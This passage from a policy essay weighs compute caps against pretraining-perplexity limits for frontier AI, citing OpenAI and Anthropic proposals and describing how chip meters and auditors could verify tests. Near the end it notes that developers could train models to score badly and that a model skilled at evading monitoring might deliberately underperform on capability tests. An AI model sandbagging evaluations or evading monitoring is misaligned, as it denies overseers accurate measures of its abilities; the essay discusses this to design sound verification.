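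Adding up the training compute of every model in a system would nominally close this gap, but it would also flag harmless uses, such as an office using one company's model to transcribe meetings and another's to summarise them. The total would also usually overstate what the system could do, because models trained on much the same text have learned many of the same things. Testing the combined system would be more informative, though a regulator could not test every combination that users might assemble.

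### A limit on perplexity instead

In late November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed measuring ability more directly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how smart their systems become and to require safeguards before each step up. Eight days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested a yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen:

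perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave them all one in two would have a perplexity of 2, so lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would commit to limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. He published results for 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to these results. Log-perplexity fell by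 about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Both larger training runs and better methods can lower perplexity, so these figures don't give a new value for r, but they suggest that estimates from before 2024 may be out of date.

Perplexity reflects improvements in pretraining methods, which a FLOP count misses. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute for this reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

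Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, one of which is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. His most telling example appears in a Chinese report on the reply, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 for overall capability, against o3's 149. A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it was the weaker model.

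Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model weaker. Critics of the proposal like to use the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, yet it could be extremely capable. Finally, he worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

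Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by an estimated 6.9 points a year when perplexity stayed the same. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Companies under a limit would probably put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

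A limit on training compute and a limit on perplexity miss different things:

| Source of new ability | Limit on training FLOP | Limit on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | Restricts it | Restricts it |
| Better pretraining methods | Misses it | Restricts it |
| More reinforcement learning | Restricts it, if the count includes it | Misses it |
| Better reinforcement learning methods | Misses it | Misses it |
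| Longer reasoning or combined models | Misses it | Misses it |

Using both would therefore be better than using either alone, but two of the five routes would stay open. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. It still supports a perplexity limit, as a first standard that companies could extend.

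They worry more about what happens when such a limit ends. Under a cap on perplexity, researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that their companies could not fully use. If somebody then stole the methods, or the limit lapsed, progress could jump. A compute limit lets developers use each improvement immediately, so fewer unused methods pile up, though unused chips may.

### What a meter could verify under a capability rule

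A perplexity test requires little arithmetic. Running the 400-billion-weight model over 100 million tokens takes about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, or ten seconds on the developer's cluster. A guarantee processor could require the test after every 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly every 35 hours, and sign a statement that the score was on the permitted side of the limit. The statement would include hashes of the weights, the test data and the test program, so the developer could not substitute a weaker model.

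A developer near the limit wants a bad score, so the usual precautions against cheating need some rethinking. The developer has no reason to train on the test data, since that would improve the score. It might instead train the model to do badly on that text, so the examiner would still have to keep the text secret until the test. Secrecy would not help if the developer made the model worse at predicting all text.

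Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data and, if necessary, train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had suppressed. A meter could help with both. The auditors could use the training records to confirm that the code they read was the code that ran, and the chips could certify how much computation went into the extra training. For a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, extra training with 1 per cent of that computation would take the whole cluster 28 hours. The auditors would still have to decide what counts as cheating. A company might have honest reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could make the model's perplexity hard to compare with that of other companies' models.

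Compute accounting would still be needed, because a company can pass any test by not submitting its best model. The verifier could require a test for every model above, say, 10^24 FLOP and use the chips' records to look for models that had skipped it. The threshold would then serve as the filter that Heim and Koessler propose, and setting it wrongly would lead to an unnecessary test or a missed one, not to a ban on harmless work.

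Kaplan would track three other things alongside pretraining loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The chips could certify tests of the first two, but a model skilled at evading monitoring might also deliberately do badly on the tests. A meter could supply part of the evidence for the third. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it divides its computing power and how much of its research AI performs, and that outside evaluators working inside the company monitor the figures. The evaluators could use metered chip-hours to see how much computing power went to AI agents doing research, but they would have to examine the work itself to find out how much faster the research was going as a result.
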